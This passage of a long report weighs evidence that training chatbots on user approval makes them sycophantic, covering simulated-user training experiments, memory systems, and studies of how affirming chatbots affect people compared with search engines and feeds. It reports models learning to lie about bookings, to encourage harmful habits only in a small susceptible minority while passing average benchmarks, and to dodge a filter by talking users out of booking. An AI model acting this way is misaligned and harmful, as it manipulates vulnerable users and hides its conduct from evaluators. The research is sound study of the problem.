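| Advice on an action | The user is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
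| Political questions | The question gives away the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking results show deception rather than affirmation, but the therapy and political results fit the third premise closely.

At first every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers considered this unrealistic for therapy conversations, so they made most users in those conversations reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement of harmful habits. The model received notes on each user's age, job, history and character, and the notes on the susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

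The invented hosts show why such a small group can matter. If 2% of them want reassurance, a chatbot that is frank with everybody gets a thumbs-up on 49.4% of answers, and one that can tell the two groups apart gets 50.2%. A company tracking average approval would barely notice the change, but approval among the 2% has tripled, from 20% to 60%. Training can respond to this difference because it adjusts the model on individual conversations, including theirs.

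The model might have relied on an existing association between "gullible" and "easy to please", so the researchers replaced that trait in the notes with a favourite colour. Susceptible users, now half the total, liked red and the rest liked blue, with details such as a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball kept at work. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described people as gullible. Nothing in ordinary writing links red to wanting encouragement, so the model must have learned the link from the feedback.

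In another version, susceptible users and other users began with identical messages, so only their later messages distinguished them. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others. This is close to cold reading, since the model adapted to cues in what each user wrote, but it made many mistakes.

Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity would have missed the problem. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored about the same on them as before. The scores are averages, and the tests contained none of the cues that set off the behaviour. A good average score for a commercial chatbot is therefore weak evidence about how it treats an unusual minority of users.

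Removing the behaviour was also difficult. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The main limit is that no real person took part. The researchers decided how many users were susceptible and what those users rewarded, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback but not how often real users give it. They ran the 2% test only in the therapy setting. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and longer ones made training unstable. The Llama model was small, though the researchers found that harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which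 has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many.

Real feedback is also much scarcer, but Meta still trained its reward model for hearts on about 100,000 replies that users had loved. If 2% of those hearts came from susceptible users, they would supply about 2,000 examples, which might be enough to learn from. Meta's published results compare average behaviour, so they don't show whether its chatbot treated any group of users differently.

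### What finished chatbots do with a profile

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tested finished chatbots instead of training new ones. The largest experiment on profiles covered here is the third part of the work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement, each in the voice of an invented person, and sent them to 14 models, varying the material placed before each message.

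| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the right person | +6.97 |
| The right profile, then a long chat with the same person | +3.53 |
| The right profile, then a long technical chat | +2.42 |
| A long personal chat and no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A profile of a different person | Little change |
| A long technical chat and no profile | −1.45 |

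Swapping the profile removes most of its effect, so the models weren't just reacting to the presence of a profile. But inappropriate agreement rose with a personal chat even when the chat came from another person, so at least some of that effect can't come from knowing the user. Perhaps a personal conversation makes a model chattier and more agreeable with anyone, while a long series of mathematics and coding questions makes it slightly stricter. The host might then get a softer answer after a long talk about feelings than after an evening of debugging a spreadsheet.

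The profile result is less clear evidence that the models predicted what would please users. Because the researchers wrote each message for a particular person, the right profile may also have made that person's claims more believable, as when a dubious medical claim comes from a nurse. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in chatbots, lists deference to a user's claimed expertise separately from agreement with the user's beliefs and praise for the user's identity. All three produce unwarranted agreement, but a model that defers to a nurse has misjudged the evidence, which is different from telling someone what they want to hear.

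Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results without any added material are better evidence that models fit their answers to what the user wants. In this condition, the models had only the user's message, with no profile or earlier conversation. The messages varied in how open the user seemed to disagreement. Averaged over the 14 models, inappropriate agreement was 14.0% when the user seemed open, 16.6% when moderately open, and 34.2% when closed. However, the closed-minded messages also differed from the open ones in wording, so the models may have been responding partly to the wording itself rather than to what it revealed about the user.

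### Two weeks with 38 students

Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking whatever they normally would. The students averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten quarrels adapted from Reddit. In each, readers had blamed the person asking. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered with no prior context, with a student's whole conversation, with a short memory profile distilled from that conversation, or with unrelated conversations of the same length.

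| Model | Sycophantic answers with no added material | Change with the student's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

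Adding a memory profile raised the share of these quarrels in which Gemini sided with the user from less than a third to about three quarters. For the first three models in the table, a short profile had far more effect than the whole conversation it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user.

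Other results count against close personal fitting. Students rated how accurately Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini had guessed their personality, and the models were not significantly more affirming when their guesses were rated more accurate. Conversations that contained nothing about the student still raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Much of the extra affirmation was therefore closer to a horoscope's, because the models became more agreeable without using what they knew about the person.

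The results for politics were different. The researchers asked Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, with and without access to the student's conversation, and students rated how well each explanation matched their views. On average, the conversation made no significant difference. But when the model could guess a student's politics very accurately from the conversation, the explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale, compared with students whose politics the model couldn't guess. The models did fit their explanations to these students, but the effect was fairly small and concerned how a model frames a topic more than whether it tells users they are right.

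Jain and colleagues seem to disagree with Bhattacharjee and colleagues about whether facts about a user make a model agree with that user more. This is probably because their questions differed. Jain's team rewrote the quarrels in its questions so that any student might have asked about them, which left little in a profile that was relevant to the answer. Bhattacharjee's team wrote each message for the person in the profile. Personal facts may increase agreement mainly when they are relevant to what the user says.

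The study by Jain and colleagues was small, and its participants were all students. A language model judged the answers, and it agreed with the majority of human judges 81.5% of the time. The researchers had to build their own memory system because companies don't let outsiders test theirs directly. Wang and colleagues likewise found, across 13 models, that profiles and retrieved memories increased sycophancy.

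### Notes that keep only the user's side

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) looked at what memory software stores. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole earlier conversation or a commercial memory system's notes on it. They measured how often the model switched to the user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly without any history.

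On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time when it had notes from a system called Mem0. With notes from two other systems, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. On science and medicine, all the rates were below 4%, probably because the model had firmer knowledge to set against the notes.

The notes kept the user's claims but often dropped the chatbot's replies. In the party example, the host might say that the sister deserved it, and the chatbot might disagree at length. The software could then store only "User believes their sister deserved to be left out." A month later, the model would read this as a fact about the host, with no record of the chatbot's objection. In a comparison of different conversations, Mem0's notes led to similar rates of sycophancy whether the chatbot had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised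 it (42.1%). When the user had accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%.

When the user had been right, accurate notes also led the model to correct 72% to 87% of its initial wrong answers to moral questions. The model seems to have given the notes a lot of weight whether or not they were accurate, which doesn't look like an attempt to please. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy without retraining the model, by including the chatbot's side of the conversation in the notes or by summarising the whole exchange.

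### Whether a different objective would remove it

These results weaken the approval argument. GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistake 5.7% of the time in one condition and 41.2% in another, and its training can't explain the difference because the model was the same in both. A company could stop using approval in training and still have a chatbot that sides with the host because its memory contains only the host's opinions.

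Models also fit their answers to the user to some extent before anyone trains them on ratings. In Yang and colleagues' opinion test, about half of the models' eventual fitting to users' views was already present after pretraining alone. This makes sense for a system that predicts text, since a passage that begins with a conservative describing their beliefs is likely to continue with a conservative opinion.

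Defenders of the argument can reply that training determines what a model does with such information. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of how people and chatbots shift each other's opinions, suggests that training models to satisfy users' preferences may predispose them to move towards a user's position. Comparisons between models support part of this reply. The same kind of memory profile that raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy by 45 points had no significant effect on GPT 5.1. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the right profile added 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, though some Claude models already almost never agreed inappropriately, so a small rise may be less impressive than it looks. Since the information was similar, the difference must come from the models, and training is the obvious candidate.

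But the reply shows only that training matters, while the third premise is about training on approval. The models in these comparisons also differ in size, sample answers and written rules, and their makers don't publish enough to separate the causes. In SmolLM3, one of Yang and colleagues' three models, the entire increase in fitting answers to users' opinions came during training to imitate sample answers. The experiment with red and blue is the best evidence that training on approval can itself shape how a model uses information about a person, but its users were simulated.

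A developer who wanted to reduce personal affirmation could reward consistency instead of approval. The benchmark behind Yang and colleagues' test of personal advice includes 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts, in which the second retells a quarrel from the other person's side. A model counts as sycophantic if it tells both people they weren't at fault. Training on a score like this would penalise a chatbot for telling both the host and the sister that they were right, without anyone having to decide which of them was. It wouldn't stop a chatbot from giving a softer answer to a host who seems unwilling to hear criticism, because both versions of the quarrel could come from someone equally unwilling.

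## How affirming chatbots affect people, compared with search engines and feeds

Suppose one host asks a chatbot about not inviting the sister, another types the question into a search engine, and a third scrolls past posts about difficult relatives. If the approval argument is right, the first host should end up more certain of being right, or less willing to apologise, than the other two. Most studies of affirming chatbots can't test this because they compare one chatbot with another, so the most relevant evidence comes from the few that compare chatbots with search engines or feeds.

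### Chatbots and search engines

A group led by Ziang Xiao of Johns Hopkins University made the most direct comparison. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), they asked 115 Americans to research a controversial question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay on it. They randomly gave 40 people a web search engine, 38 a chatbot built on GPT-4, and 37 the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and nine were neutral. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral.

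They measured how far each person's queries leaned towards what that person already believed, using the percentage of queries that fitted the belief minus the percentage that went against it. Three queries in favour and two against would give a lean of 20 points. They scored the sentences of the essays the same way. In a second experiment, another 148 people used a chatbot that either supported or opposed their existing view without telling them so.

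| What participants used | Lean of their queries | Lean of their essays |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.5 | 35.4 |
| Neutral chatbot | 15.0 | 34.8 |
| Neutral chatbot with links | 16.2 | 34.8 |
| Agreeing chatbot | 42.9 | 51.7 |
| Opposing chatbot | 12.3 | 15.6 |

People made only three or four queries each, so the gap between web search and the neutral chatbots is about half a query per person. The researchers suggest that people express more of their opinions in a conversation than in a search. One participant told the chatbot that American college was "disgusting overpriced and greedy", which few people would type into a search box. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how people express themselves rather than what they hope to find.

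People using web search were also selective in which articles they clicked. On average, they opened 4.5 that agreed with them and 3.3 that disagreed, a difference that a measure based on queries doesn't capture. Urminsky's studies found one-sided phrasing in Google searches too, so the gap in queries between chatbots and web search may not hold everywhere.

The one-sided queries hardly changed attitudes in any of the first three groups, and the groups' essays were equally one-sided. Participants then rated two new articles, one from each side. On a five-point scale, people who had used a neutral chatbot agreed with the article that supported their view 1.8 or 1.9 points more than with the other, compared with 0.8 points for people who had used web search. That is a large difference after about 20 minutes, but the groups were small and nobody had rated similar articles beforehand, so the result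 needs to be replicated.

Training on approval probably does not explain the difference between web search and the neutral chatbots. Participants found neither kind of system biased, and the chatbots had instructions not to take sides. The conversational format alone seems to have made people's questions more one-sided.

Agreement had a larger effect. When the chatbot sided with its user, the lean of the queries rose to 43 points, or about one and a half queries per person. The essays also leaned further, and attitudes moved 0.27 points on a six-point scale in the direction people already favoured, though the difference in attitudes from the neutral chatbot narrowly missed statistical significance. Sharma, Liao and Xiao reused the neutral group from their first experiment, which makes this comparison a little weaker than a fully randomised one. They also didn't test a search engine that slanted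 its results towards the user, which might have had the same effect.

### Why people argue less with a chatbot

A conversation can also affect how much people resist what they read. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Arguing makes people think of reasons for the view they already hold, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade.

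Tomaino and Jung propose that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of doing so with an AI. Participants argued more when told that the AI was open to persuasion, and the AI's advantage shrank. People are wrong about at least some chatbots, which back down readily.

The AI also lost its advantage over a person when participants read a message they couldn't reply to. Readers can't reply to books, newspaper articles or search results either. If this result generalizes, chatbots have a persuasive advantage that older media lack, but it comes from dialogue and from people's beliefs about machines, so a chatbot not trained on approval would have it too.

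This advantage can also work against what the user already thinks. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined how dialogues with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they held and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI. If a chatbot can talk people out of a conspiracy theory, it can presumably also talk someone further into a quarrel, so the side it takes matters a great deal.

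### How much more chatbots affirm than people do

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This could mean that the models' rate was 1.49 times the human rate, or that it was 49 percentage points higher.

On general requests for advice, the models in the study endorsed people's actions more than twice as often as humans did, so "49 percent more likely", as Scientific American put it, understates the gap. The study's graph shows each model's difference from the human rate of 39% in percentage points. The average difference in the detailed results is about 48 points, which puts the models' rate at roughly 87%. Raising 39% by about half would give only 58%.

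The 87% figure covers only answers that explicitly affirmed the user's action or explicitly declined to, which for a typical model was 885 answers out of 3,027. In the rest, the model presumably gave advice without judging the action.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the study, which has the same title, that the human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. The 39% therefore partly measures older media. Newspaper advice columns also have to please readers, yet the human answers endorsed what the person had done much less often than the chatbots did.

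### What affirmation did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, after preregistering their main analyses. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel that Reddit readers had blamed on the person who posted about it. They then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

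| Experiment | Participants | Effect of affirmation on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people already have firm views about their own lives, but a full point is still a large effect for one conversation. The replies also affected people's letters to the other person. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

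Warm, human-sounding wording made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things. In Meta's experiment with hearts, training on approval mostly made the chatbot more cheerful. If the findings on wording carry over to that chatbot, its cheerful tone and exclamation marks were fairly harmless, and it matters more whether training also changed whose side the chatbot took.

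The label also made no significant difference to how a reply affected people's judgement of the quarrel, although they trusted the reply more when they believed a person had written it. Tomaino's result helps explain this, since these participants read a reply they couldn't respond to, and an AI had no special advantage in that situation. For the approval argument, this means that one affirming reply from a friend or a columnist can do as much damage as one from a chatbot, and the difference is in how often people receive such replies.

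All three experiments compared affirmation with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the effect came from each. Suppose the host would rate their own rightness at 4.7 before talking to anyone. A one-point gap between the two groups could mean that affirmation raised the rating to 5.2 and disapproval lowered it to 4.2, or that affirmation raised it to 5.7 and disapproval had no effect. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants often took neutral replies as implicit agreement.

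In a later study of 1,099 people, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one. They found that one conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. They didn't measure quite the same things as Cheng's team, so both results can be right. But this result suggests that some of the difference in Cheng's experiments came from the disapproving chatbot making people reconsider.

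### Whether people notice

Participants trusted the affirming replies more, rated them as better, and said they were more likely to return with similar questions (about 13% more likely in two of the experiments). They also often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford University, where Cheng works, concludes in its account of the study (2026) that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable.

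The university suggests that the style of the replies is part of the reason, since the models seldom told people outright that they were right. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The reply called it unconventional but said it seemed to "stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. This reads like analysis, and a person who takes it that way has no reason to discount it. In the experiment that varied the label, affirmation affected people more if they thought its author was objective.

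Xiao's group found something similar with political questions. People noticed when a chatbot was biased against them, but those whose chatbot agreed with them did not rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral one. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, participants did rate an affirming chatbot as more validating than the alternatives. So people can evidently notice that a chatbot agrees with them without concluding that it agrees too much. The host may well think that the chatbot considered both sides and decided the host was right.

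### What people choose

Hall and Hart published an experiment on three chatbots in October 2026. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the study, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that was on their mind and discussed it with one of the chatbots. One affirmed their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

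People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one on liking, enjoyment and effort, which makes experiments with deliberately affirming chatbots more relevant to everyday use. However, Lee doesn't say how large any of the differences were. Longer replies are also only a rough sign of thought, since someone defending a bad decision may write at length.

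Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants each hold a short conversation about a personal problem with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then pick one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the affirming chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging chatbot more often called its advice objective.

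In another part of the study, 228 people rated how much various kinds of support would matter to them. They valued practical information about equally from an AI or someone close to them, but wanted understanding, care and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close. The affirming chatbot supplied the kinds of support that people preferred to get from friends and family.

### Three weeks of affirmation

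The psychologist Anat Perry's commentary *In defense of social friction* defends the disagreement and effort that other people bring into our lives. Perry objects that sycophantic AI distorts how people judge social situations and behave in them. Perry told Scientific American that a chatbot's subtle flattery "makes us feel good", which helps explain why people don't miss the friction. People may need a friend who asks what the other person in a conflict would say, even if that friend is less pleasant company.

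Ibrahim and colleagues, citing Perry, tested over three weeks whether constant affirmation changes what people expect of one another. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was often considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship.

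By the end, people who used the affirming chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral chatbot. This lower satisfaction seemed to depend on how the chatbot compared with the people they knew. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, while the gap in the affirming group was only 0.13 points.

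These effects are small, and some of the feared ones did not appear. People with the affirming chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, felt no less understood by them, and showed no loss of intellectual humility. The result fits Perry's worry about expectations better than the worry that people will abandon their friends. The study also doesn't show what three weeks of a flattering feed would have done, because it gave the people without a chatbot no other activity instead.

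### The loop between preference and product

Together these studies suggest a loop. People prefer a chatbot that affirms them, so they rate it highly and return to it. The company learns from those reactions and makes its next version more affirming, which people like even more. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already and companies have little reason to stop it.

There is good evidence that people prefer chatbots that agree with them. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports further research from the University of Michigan, in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. But most of these studies asked people what they liked or intended to do. Xiao's group recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. When the neutral chatbots agreed with people, 78% of the clicks were thumbs-up, compared with 84% when they disagreed.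 This sample of fewer than 50 clicks can't overturn the other results, but it suggests that people who like agreement may not click thumbs-up to show it.

Users' reactions do sometimes shape the product, as they did with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A company can also make a style more common than the preference for it by offering a single default. In Ibrahim's experiment, 45.4% of people preferred a chatbot that didn't set out to affirm them, but they would all get an affirming one if a company gave everyone the most popular style.

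Nobody has yet followed the whole loop through several versions of a product. There is also little sign that affirmation makes people want more of it. In the three-week study, people with the affirming chatbot increasingly felt that it understood them, but where they would look for advice shifted early and then held steady. Companies can also interrupt the loop, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update within days.

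A faster loop can occur inside a single conversation. Xiao's agreeing chatbot led users to ask more one-sided questions, which encourage one-sided answers. The host asks why the sister overreacted, gets some reasons, and asks for more. The loop needs no further training, though training can determine how readily the chatbot agrees.

### Whether demand is the real cause

Hall and Hart's title asks whether AI encourages lax thinking or whether the human preference for validation makes AI do so, and Lee says they lean towards the second answer. If they are right, this preference is the cause of chatbots' affirmation, and training on user approval is only the method of producing it. Companies sell what people want, so any medium that depended on a market would end up affirming its customers, as newspapers do when they slant the news towards their readers' beliefs.

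Several results support this. People chose affirmation when they had alternatives, and affirming words had the same effect on them when labeled as coming from a human. Lee also cites simulated conversations in which telling the chatbot not to reinforce users' beliefs just to please them reduced its affirmation of delusions by 73.8%. If affirmation is that easy to reduce, a company that lets its chatbot keep flattering people probably has commercial reasons.

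Hall and Hart's experiment shows that people like affirmation and that the default chatbot's manner resembles it, but not where that manner came from. We would expect the same results if the chatbot had learned to flatter by imitating sample answers. The product may also have created some of the demand for affirmation, rather than only meeting a demand that already existed. People told Ibrahim's team that they mainly wanted understanding and recognition from those close to them, and then preferred the chatbot that provided them.

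The human answers in Cheng's comparison are harder to reconcile with the objection. Advice columns have to attract readers and Reddit replies rise through votes, so both depend on approval. Yet together they endorsed people's actions in only 39% of cases, probably because most of the approval comes from bystanders. Someone reading about the host's party for entertainment doesn't need to hear that the host was right, and may enjoy hearing the opposite. A chatbot answers in private, where the only person who can approve or object is the one who wants reassurance.

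It matters whose approval a medium depends on, so "any market-driven medium would do the same" is too strong. But paid raters are bystanders too, and chatbots that learned mainly from them still affirm people far more than columnists do, which is a problem for the approval argument. Perhaps raters try to imagine what the user would like, while Reddit voters judge who was at fault. If so, the instructions companies give their raters may matter as much as the use of approval itself.

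### The missing comparison with feeds

No study in this report gives some people a chatbot and others a feed and follows both groups for months. Researchers have run long experiments on feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), they asked volunteers to keep a browser extension installed for five months that changed what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, but the study had no chatbot group.

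Longer studies of chatbots have the opposite gap. In a four-week trial of ChatGPT, every group used the chatbot, as *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* points out. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks with people who played digital word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Its users reported more desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, but not after three.

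Surveys can cover more ordinary use, but they can't separate cause from effect. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used a chatbot more intensively had higher well-being, while those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being. The paper notes that research on social media, television and gaming has also found that how people use a medium often matters more than how much. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) questioned people twice and linked companionship with a chatbot to less time with others in person and, through that, to slightly lower well-being. Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots. Neither study isolates the effect of affirmation from the effects of a companion chatbot's other behavior.

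A proper test would need at least four groups, each using one of an affirming chatbot, a neutral chatbot, a feed ranked by approval or a chronological feed. Researchers would compare how much more harm the affirming chatbot does than the neutral one with how much more harm the approval-ranked feed does than the chronological one. Because people don't ask feeds who was right in a quarrel, the researchers would also need an outcome that applies to both technologies, such as how people handle their next real quarrel.

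The cost may explain why no one has run such an experiment. Ibrahim's team found an effect on social satisfaction of 0.2 standard deviations. If a feed ranked by approval had half that effect, the usual formula gives about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or more than 12,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. Participants would also have to stay with their assigned technology for months. Meta has both a chatbot and several feeds, and could recruit that many people in a day.

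## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

According to the fourth premise, chatbots are a different kind of technology, so past experience with new media offers little reassurance about them. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a difference of kind rather than of degree.

A feature that every earlier information technology lacked would make chatbots different in kind only if the feature matters. Pocket calculators need power and abacuses don't, but that doesn't make the history of the abacus irrelevant to calculators.

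A better test is whether chatbots bypass the safeguards that helped people cope with earlier media. Different people could read the same newspaper, a careful reader could buy a second paper with the opposite slant, and someone using a search engine could see several sources at once. If chatbots combine old features in a way that bypasses such safeguards, past experience is a poor guide to them, even if none of the features is new.

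### Five features

| Technology | Approval in the training objective | Model of the user | Composing rather than selecting | Two-way dialogue | An answer no one else sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | No, since nobody trains them | No | Composed once, for everyone | No | No |
| Calculators | No | No | Computes a fixed result | No | Yes, but anyone can reproduce it |
| Search engines | Clicks, if those count as approval | Sometimes | Mostly selects | Barely, by searching again | The list can be private, but the pages are public |
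| Feeds | Yes, in part | Yes | Selects | Only through reactions | The mix is private, but most posts aren't |
| Chatbots | Usually raters' approval, sometimes users' | Yes, at least from the conversation | Composes for each user | Yes | Yes, by default |

Feeds had the first two features before chatbots did. ELIZA held private conversations in 1966 and crudely composed its replies from the user's own words. So none of the five features is wholly new, and any difference in kind must come from their combination. People disagree about which part of the combination matters, and some deny that it makes a difference in kind.

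### Approval combined with composition

The approval argument is most persuasive when it combines training on approval with the ability to compose text for an individual user. Unlike a feed or a book, a chatbot with both features can write whatever that user would most like to read.

To see what these two features do without dialogue, imagine an online encyclopaedia that rewrites its entries for each reader and learns from a button marked "I liked this". It can't converse and never calls itself "I". The host looks up family estrangement and reads that distance from relatives can be healthy, while the sister reads in the same entry that exclusion can do lasting harm. Both statements may be true, but the sister can't see what the host read, and no editor can check millions of versions.

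Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula for newspapers shows how a shared text protects readers who disagree. Suppose the evidence on some question stands at 0, half the readers believe +3 and half believe −3, and all of them dislike slant and contradiction equally. A publisher who has to print one encyclopaedia for everyone, and wants to please readers on average, does best by reporting 0, because any move towards one half would annoy the other half more than it pleased the first. A publisher who can write a version for each reader does best by reporting +1.5 to one half and −1.5 to the other. Personal versions are less accurate here because the readers' disagreement no longer keeps the text at 0. If every reader believed +3, the shared text would already report +1.5, and personal versions would make nothing worse. A shared text is therefore especially valuable on questions that divide its readers.

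If only the objective changed, so that the encyclopaedia was trained on how well readers did in a quiz on the evidence, editors still couldn't check every version. But training would no longer push the text towards what the host hopes to read. In this example, slant is hard to catch because each version is written privately, and training on approval determines which way the text slants.

An encyclopaedia that had learned to write by imitating agreeable texts would also tend to please its readers, even if they never rated it. Much of chatbots' flattery seems to arise this way. Chatbots can therefore pass the safeguards test whether or not they were trained on approval. This is a problem for the fourth premise, which is supposed to follow from the other three.

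People who hold this view would change the training objective. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) propose penalising uncritical agreement and rewarding models for correcting users, pointing out uncertainty and presenting other perspectives. They suggest measuring how often a model accepts a false premise, how often it corrects an error without being asked, and how much its answers change when the user rewords a question slightly. Only the last measure would be easy to apply to the host's quarrel, because it doesn't require knowing who was right.

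### The same companies and the same incentives

Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders see continuity between AI and earlier technologies. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published on Schneier on Security, they call today's AI untrustworthy "for the same reasons that search engines and social media platforms are". They blame the priorities of the companies that own them. Google has earned more than $1.6 trillion from advertising since 2001, and Schneier and Sanders think its search engine now serves the company better than it serves users. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. Someone planning a holiday might then wonder whether the chatbot recommended an airline because it was the best choice or because the airline had paid.

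The approval argument does not cover this danger, because an airline's payment could shape the answer whether or not the user likes the answer, much as advertisers' money has shaped search results. But Schneier and Sanders also say that AI's potential for influence is "much greater", because it can respond to a person's own questions and concerns instead of filtering static content. They compare this to the difference between reading a textbook and talking to its author. They therefore see continuity with earlier technologies in the causes, but expect larger effects.

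The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of continuity, because of the title of their essay, AI as Normal Technology. In a 2025 guide to the essay, they explain that "normal" means people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies divide into normal and abnormal ones. AI's benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys it, which gives companies, governments and users many chances to intervene.

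Narayanan and Kapoor's guide mentions flattery as an example of how unpredictable normal technology can be. They say the harms from sycophancy surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. Cars and social media also had effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. So even if chatbots are continuous with earlier technologies, it doesn't follow that they will turn out fine. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the ability to respond quickly to harms that no one foresaw.

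The technology writer Max Read takes a more critical view of this continuity. In a discussion at Read Max, he describes AI as normal because it is "continuous with the trends, cultures, and business models of Silicon Valley".

*AI is not normal technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's inference from history, arguing that AI could have gradual effects, at least at first, without being continuous with past technologies. This objection matters less for flattery, because its effects can arrive quickly. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, went out to all of ChatGPT's users within days. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws about the harms that generative AI is already causing, so someone could accept their whole argument and still want to regulate flattering chatbots now.

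If the incentives are the problem, the remedy is to change the business model. Schneier and Sanders want governments to fund public AI models, give people control over their data, ban advertisements for dangerous products and require companies to disclose paid endorsements. They also hope that companies selling subscriptions will need to earn customers' trust. These measures would help with the airline, but subscriptions could make flattery worse, because a subscriber who dislikes the answers can cancel. A public model wouldn't depend on subscribers, but it could still learn to flatter from ratings or sample answers.

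### Dialogue and a human manner

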